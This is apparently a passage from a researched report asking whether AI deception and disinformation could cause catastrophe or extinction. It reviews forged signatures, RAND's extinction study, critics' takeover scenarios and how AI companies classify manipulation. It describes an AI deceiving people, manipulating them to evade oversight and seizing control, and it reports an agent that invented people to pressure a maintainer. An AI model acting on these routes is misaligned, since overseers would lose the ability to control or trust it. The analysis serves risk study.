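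If he is right, a forger might be able to work out a private key from the public one, without stealing anything. The fake order to the vaccine official could then have a valid signature, which might lead her to skip the callback. Breaking a code also goes beyond the strict reading of "information alone". The sealed codes that American missile crews use are probably safe from this kind of attack, because they are secrets shared in advance and have no public key.

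Changing to new signatures before anyone can forge the old ones would prevent most of the harm. Secret messages are harder to protect, because an enemy may have already recorded them to decrypt later. But products already include post-quantum methods for agreeing on secret keys, while post-quantum signatures lag behind, according to a MITRE finding described in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026). MITRE is a non-profit that does research for the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, but the deadline for signatures in the most important US federal systems is the end of 2031.

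### The cost of doubting true messages

Every check also delays genuine messages. In January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send those phones a correction. The governor learned within minutes that the alert was false, but he was slow to say so on Twitter, partly because he couldn't remember the login details meant to keep impostors out of his account.

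Ignoring a true warning can be far worse. In the first half of 1941, Stalin received dozens of warnings that Germany would soon invade the Soviet Union. He suspected that Britain was trying to draw him into a war, and days before the attack he accused a well-placed source in the German air force of spreading disinformation. Germany invaded on 22 June and destroyed more than 1,000 Soviet aircraft on the first day, many of them on the ground. Stalin had some reason to be suspicious, because some warnings had given dates that passed without an attack and Germany was spreading false explanations for its troop movements. A leader who has seen hundreds of deepfakes would have similar reasons to doubt a true warning.

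Whether to check a message before acting on it depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the message is true, *L* the loss from acting on a false one, and *D* the loss from delaying action on a true one. If the check reliably exposes fakes, it is worth doing when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *pD*.

Suppose the vaccine would save 100,000 lives and, if the warning is true, an hour's delay would lead to ten deaths. Even if the official is 99% sure of the message, acting at once would cause 1,000 deaths on average, while checking first would cause about ten. But if a needless evacuation would cause one death and an hour's delay before a real tsunami would cause 5,000, people should leave at once even if the tsunami warning has only a 10% chance of being true.

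The two cases suggest a rule of acting on urgent warnings when the action is reversible and checking them first when it isn't. The rule is hardest to follow when waiting also seems irreversible, as it may to a leader who fears losing his nuclear weapons to a first strike.

### Is forgery or verification gaining?

Forgers may gain the advantage because forgery keeps getting cheaper while many checks are getting weaker. People can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one, detectors fall behind new programs, and forgers can remove watermarks or fake camera records. Each victim's contact list helps impostors approach the next target. AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. Defenders have to replace old systems everywhere, because a forger needs to find only one place that still uses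 them.

The strongest checks, however, work even when nobody spots the fake. Better voice cloning doesn't help an attacker get past a callback or a call to the laboratory. The new cryptographic standards already exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This time the discoverers told the US government about the flaws, though they may not have been the first to find them.

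Forgery is clearly gaining on verification wherever people judge a message by how it looks or sounds. Verification can stay ahead for the few acts that could kill millions, because institutions can tolerate slow and inconvenient checks on those acts. But the FBI can only recommend callbacks, and officials who conduct government business on ordinary messaging apps may be out of the habit of making them. Checking whether a claim is true will also get harder if AI writes more of the reports officials consult. For example, a call to the laboratory protects the vaccine only if someone there has looked at the doses instead of relying on an AI's summary of them.

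## Where does research on disinformation stop short of existential claims?

Few people who study disinformation (false or misleading information spread on purpose) claim that it could wipe out humanity. Most study harm to elections, public health or trust. Those who go further usually argue that disinformation makes another danger worse, such as nuclear war. The closest thing to a direct test of the extinction claim comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, whose researchers concluded that persuading people is one of four abilities an AI would need to kill everyone.

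### "Existential" threats to democracy

Despite its title, Just Security's 2022 article *The Existential Threat of AI-Enhanced Disinformation Operations* is about the future of liberal democracy and of shared standards of truth. The author writes in the first paragraph that nobody need fear an "imminent cyborg apocalypse". As fakes multiply, citizens may stop believing that anyone can know what is true, and politicians who promise to restore order may then win support for restricting free speech and other rights.

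Philosophers would call that outcome existential only if the resulting regimes took permanent control of the whole world, and the author doesn't argue that they would. The author also makes only modest claims about what AI had achieved by 2022. Political deepfakes were largely absent from the 2020 American presidential election. Before invading Ukraine, Russia reportedly planned to fake a Ukrainian attack on Russian civilians using actors and corpses instead of deepfakes. Fakes have become much more common since then, as the 2026 war with Iran showed.

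The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* devoted its March 2026 issue to disinformation, which Drollette called a "multiplier of existential threat" in the introduction. In Lin's scenarios, that threat is nuclear war. Drollette begins with the Trojan Horse, which illustrates the idea. The trick got a few Greek soldiers inside Troy, but it took the rest of the army to destroy the city.

Drollette also worries that a general distrust of evidence endangers health care, journalism, democracy and the response to climate change. He doesn't explain how damage to any of these would lead to an existential catastrophe. He thinks people can still improve matters by tackling the supply of misinformation, the demand for it and the ways it spreads.

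### Manipulation as an aid to loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) classes manipulation as a malicious use of AI, along with other crime, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The harms it lists from manipulation include fraud, the spread of extremist views, dependence on AI companions and the loss of public trust in information, none of which involves mass death.

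Real-world manipulation with AI has been described as documented "but not yet widespread". AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little evidence that people had widely shared the content these operations produced.

Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control in a different part of their survey, under malfunctions. They use the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the section on manipulation, they mention the connection in only part of one sentence, where they say that manipulative messages could help an AI evade oversight. Evading oversight would remove one obstacle, but the AI would still need to be able to survive and act on its own.

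They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. But their evidence ended in December 2025, several months before AISI found an agent inventing people to put pressure on a software maintainer. They also said that manipulation could become much more dangerous as developers train models on users' reactions and people come to depend on them, or that its effects could level off because persuasion is harder outside the laboratory.

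### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study started with human extinction and examined whether AI could cause it. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation if anyone survived.

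The team examined three means of destruction:

| Means | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| All of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear weapons | Probably not | Too few weapons to kill a dispersed population or contaminate all farmland |
| A combination of engineered diseases | Plausibly | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases | Possibly | Making a few hundred million tonnes without being stopped |

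The disease scenario shows how much harder it is to cause extinction than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill more than 99.99995% of people, including people on remote islands that had closed their harbours.

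Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The amount needed to make the whole planet uninhabitable is less than the weight of plastic people produce each year.

The results therefore support the team's hypothesis only in part. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be "immensely challenging" and could not happen by accident, but he doesn't rule it out. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis easier to defend, since a scenario can be worth worrying about without being certain to work. The study covered only three methods, so it can't rule out extinction by another.

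The team also worked out what an AI would need in order to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

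The team concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any one of the four requirements. Persuasion and concealment make up only the third, which counts against the view that words alone could cause extinction.

A defender of that view could reply that persuasion might also meet the second requirement, since an AI that directs the people who run a chemical plant effectively controls the plant. This is a fair point and fits the strict reading of "information alone".

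The fourth requirement is harder to get around. An AI that can only send messages needs people to carry out its plans, so it loses helpers as it kills people. Once the power and telephone networks fail, it can't reach the survivors or send anyone to find them.

The AI could avoid this problem if the harm continued on its own after people had started it, as it would with long-lasting greenhouse gases. But even at ten million tonnes a year, producing 300 million tonnes would take 30 years. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of a single banned gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. An operation more than 700 times as large would be very hard to hide, and the AI would have to deceive all its workers and every government for decades.

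RAND's study is good evidence against extinction by information alone, but not against a catastrophe that kills millions. Vermeer calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic", and his team's full report treats deceiving people with authority over nuclear weapons as a serious risk.

He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He would instead reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and pay for research on AI safety. The first two measures would limit the damage a deceived person could do, even if nobody detected the deception.

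### Does an AI need to kill everyone?

Critics replied that the study addressed the wrong question, because people who seize power rarely kill all their subjects. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of the world in a similar way could cause extinction later by any method it liked. The critics also saw no reason why an AI much cleverer than the researchers would limit itself to the three methods they had examined.

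The RAND study leaves out a permanent loss of control, which would be existential even if nobody died. An AI that could cause this would not need to meet RAND's fourth requirement, because it could keep people alive to work for it.

But the example of Rotterdam doesn't show that messages could bring about such a loss of control. The Dutch commander surrendered after German bombers destroyed Rotterdam's centre and Germany threatened to bomb other cities. The threat was only a message, but the bombers made it credible. An AI without weapons would have to bluff or win over people who had them. The critics imagined an AI that hacks the media and steals money from banks to hire helpers, which goes beyond the strict reading.

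They also argued that an AI could use stories to shape people's beliefs until nobody wanted to resist. People have fought wars for false beliefs, but permanent control through deception would require people to stay deceived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year that people discover the deception and throw off the AI's control. The AI would have about a 37% chance of keeping control for 100 years and about a 0.004% chance of keeping it for 1,000. It would probably use its early years in power to acquire something more reliable than words, such as robots or weapons, and would then no longer depend on information alone.

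### How rules and companies classify manipulation

Regulators and AI companies have to decide which dangers developers should test for. In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who drafted the code's rules for the most advanced models expected those rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

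Those rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, name four risks that every signatory company must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of "high-stakes decision-makers", so it would include a forged call to a military commander. But the only consequences the drafters mention are damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

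The drafters also list the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" as a possible source of all four risks, and they mention deception again in their definition of loss of control. The code thus treats manipulation both as a danger in itself and as something that can worsen other dangers.

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes extra precautions. The first version, published in May 2024, had no level for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added one in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. In King (2026), *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company calls this level "exploratory".

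The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps manipulation in its section on misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. A separate section covers AI that pursues goals its developers never intended, with levels for stealth and automated AI research. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

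King also cautions that people's behaviour in the company's experiments may not predict what they would do in real life. The company is now looking for ethical ways to test manipulation in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, but even these would be very different from a decision about nuclear weapons.

OpenAI went in the opposite direction and then partly reversed course. Its first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main dangers. The highest level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to what people have in mind when they say words could be enough. In April 2025 the company removed the category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

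- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to having that ability.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, without advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

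OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The criteria are a good reason to leave out the erosion of trust, which is slow, hard to measure and possible without AI. They are a weaker reason to leave out a deception that starts a war, because its harm would be severe, immediate and irreversible. It could be excluded only because the path to war seemed implausible, nobody could test for it, or a human impostor could do the same.

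Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best features of the first version, and pointed out that it was no longer even listed as a subject for further research.

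OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a danger in its own right but was still studying parts of it as a means to other harms. One of its research categories, the ability to carry out long plans without human direction, includes tricking people where the plan requires it. Another covers deception that undermines a model's safeguards.

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a separate danger, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote this document to meet legal requirements, including California's AI law and the European code, and still uses its *Preparedness Framework*. The new document lists the same four risks as the European code. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sets out three levels of capability for the other three risks, but does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is at an early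 stage of working out how to assess the risk.

OpenAI's definition is also narrower in emphasis than the European one. It mentions influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion, but omits the phrase about high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for a campaign that needs thousands of messages, because investigators can find the pattern and close the accounts. A single forged order leaves no such pattern, so OpenAI might discover it only after someone had obeyed it.

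| Source | How it classifies manipulation | Harm it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | A malicious use of AI | Exploitation, loss of trust, help for an AI in evading oversight |
| EU code, 2025 | One of four risks that companies must assess | Damage to democracy and fundamental rights |
| Google DeepMind, 2025–2026 | A form of misuse, with an exploratory threshold | Severe harm from changed beliefs and behaviour |
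| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not tracked | Manipulation of political views, influence operations |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | One of four risks, but with no levels | Influence operations, election interference |

### Why the research stops there

Researchers mostly study what they can measure. In a few weeks they can find out whether a conversation changed someone's opinion, vote or willingness to sign a petition. Estimating deaths from these results would require knowing who would act on the new belief and what they could destroy. The study of Rwandan radio is unusual because it measured participation in killing, which was possible only because a genocide had already happened and courts had kept records.

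Disasters that have never happened leave no records. For this reason, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes of "deep uncertainty" and problems of method in his review of possible causes of extinction. The short history of convincing synthetic media makes the problem worse. Suppose cheap voice cloning has been available for four years and has not yet caused a catastrophe. The chance of four such years would be about 96% if the true risk were 1% a year, and about 99.96% if it were 0.01% a year. The four years are therefore almost no help in deciding which figure is right, although over a century the first would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe and the second a 1% chance.

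Researchers who study disinformation and those who study existential risk also make little use of each other's work, though nobody seems to have counted how often they cite one another. Their questions barely overlap. Disinformation researchers ask who saw a message and whether it changed their minds. RAND's team asked how many people a weapon could kill, and treated persuasion as a requirement without estimating how hard it would be to meet. Kasirzadeh and Bales are among the few who have tried to connect the subjects, and they rely more on scenarios and argument than on data.

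The *International AI Safety Report* had informal reviewers from both groups, including Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt, who run persuasion experiments, and ÓhÉigeartaigh. But its section on manipulation contains very little about loss of control.

Differing definitions of "catastrophe" obscure the gap between research on disinformation and existential claims. California's AI law applies the term "catastrophic risk" to incidents that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI uses the same figures in its 2026 framework. Its 2025 framework referred to thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Bostrom and Cirkovic set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths, and RAND's team counted only human extinction. A fake evacuation order that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold but fall far below the ones used by Bostrom and Cirkovic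 or RAND. People who agree about the evidence can therefore seem to disagree about whether AI deception is a catastrophic risk.

### Low risk or no study?

A lack of existential claims in the literature could mean that researchers looked for a danger and found little, or that they never looked. A study counts as a finding of low risk only if its results would have been different had the risk been high.

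Some studies could have found the opposite of what they did. If AI fakes had dominated the elections of 2024, the counts that Simon and Altay collected would have been high, so their low figures are evidence that fears about elections were overblown. If AI-run influence operations had reached huge audiences, the companies would probably have found more sharing in their investigations, although they can't see campaigns that use models running on private computers. RAND's calculation about nuclear weapons could also have had the opposite result.

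No published experiment has tested whether forged evidence could lead an experienced commander to order an attack, or whether an AI could deceive a safety committee for a year. OpenAI's framework does not define a dangerous level of manipulation, so it can't be used to record that a model has reached one. The lack of a warning from published experiments or the framework is therefore not evidence that the danger is small.

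Responses to this ignorance differ. The Future of Life Institute's text invokes the precautionary principle, especially for risks that science can't yet fully assess, so a lack of data is not an excuse to ignore a danger. Under OpenAI's 2025 criteria, by contrast, a danger that nobody can measure doesn't qualify for tracking. Vermeer accepts that extinction is possible but doesn't think an uncertain danger justifies giving up the benefits of AI. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma," because governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

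Some of the missing studies could be done safely and without much difficulty. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A government could similarly send forged instructions to officials who control vaccines, dams or weapons stores, count how many called to check, and stop each exercise before anyone acted.
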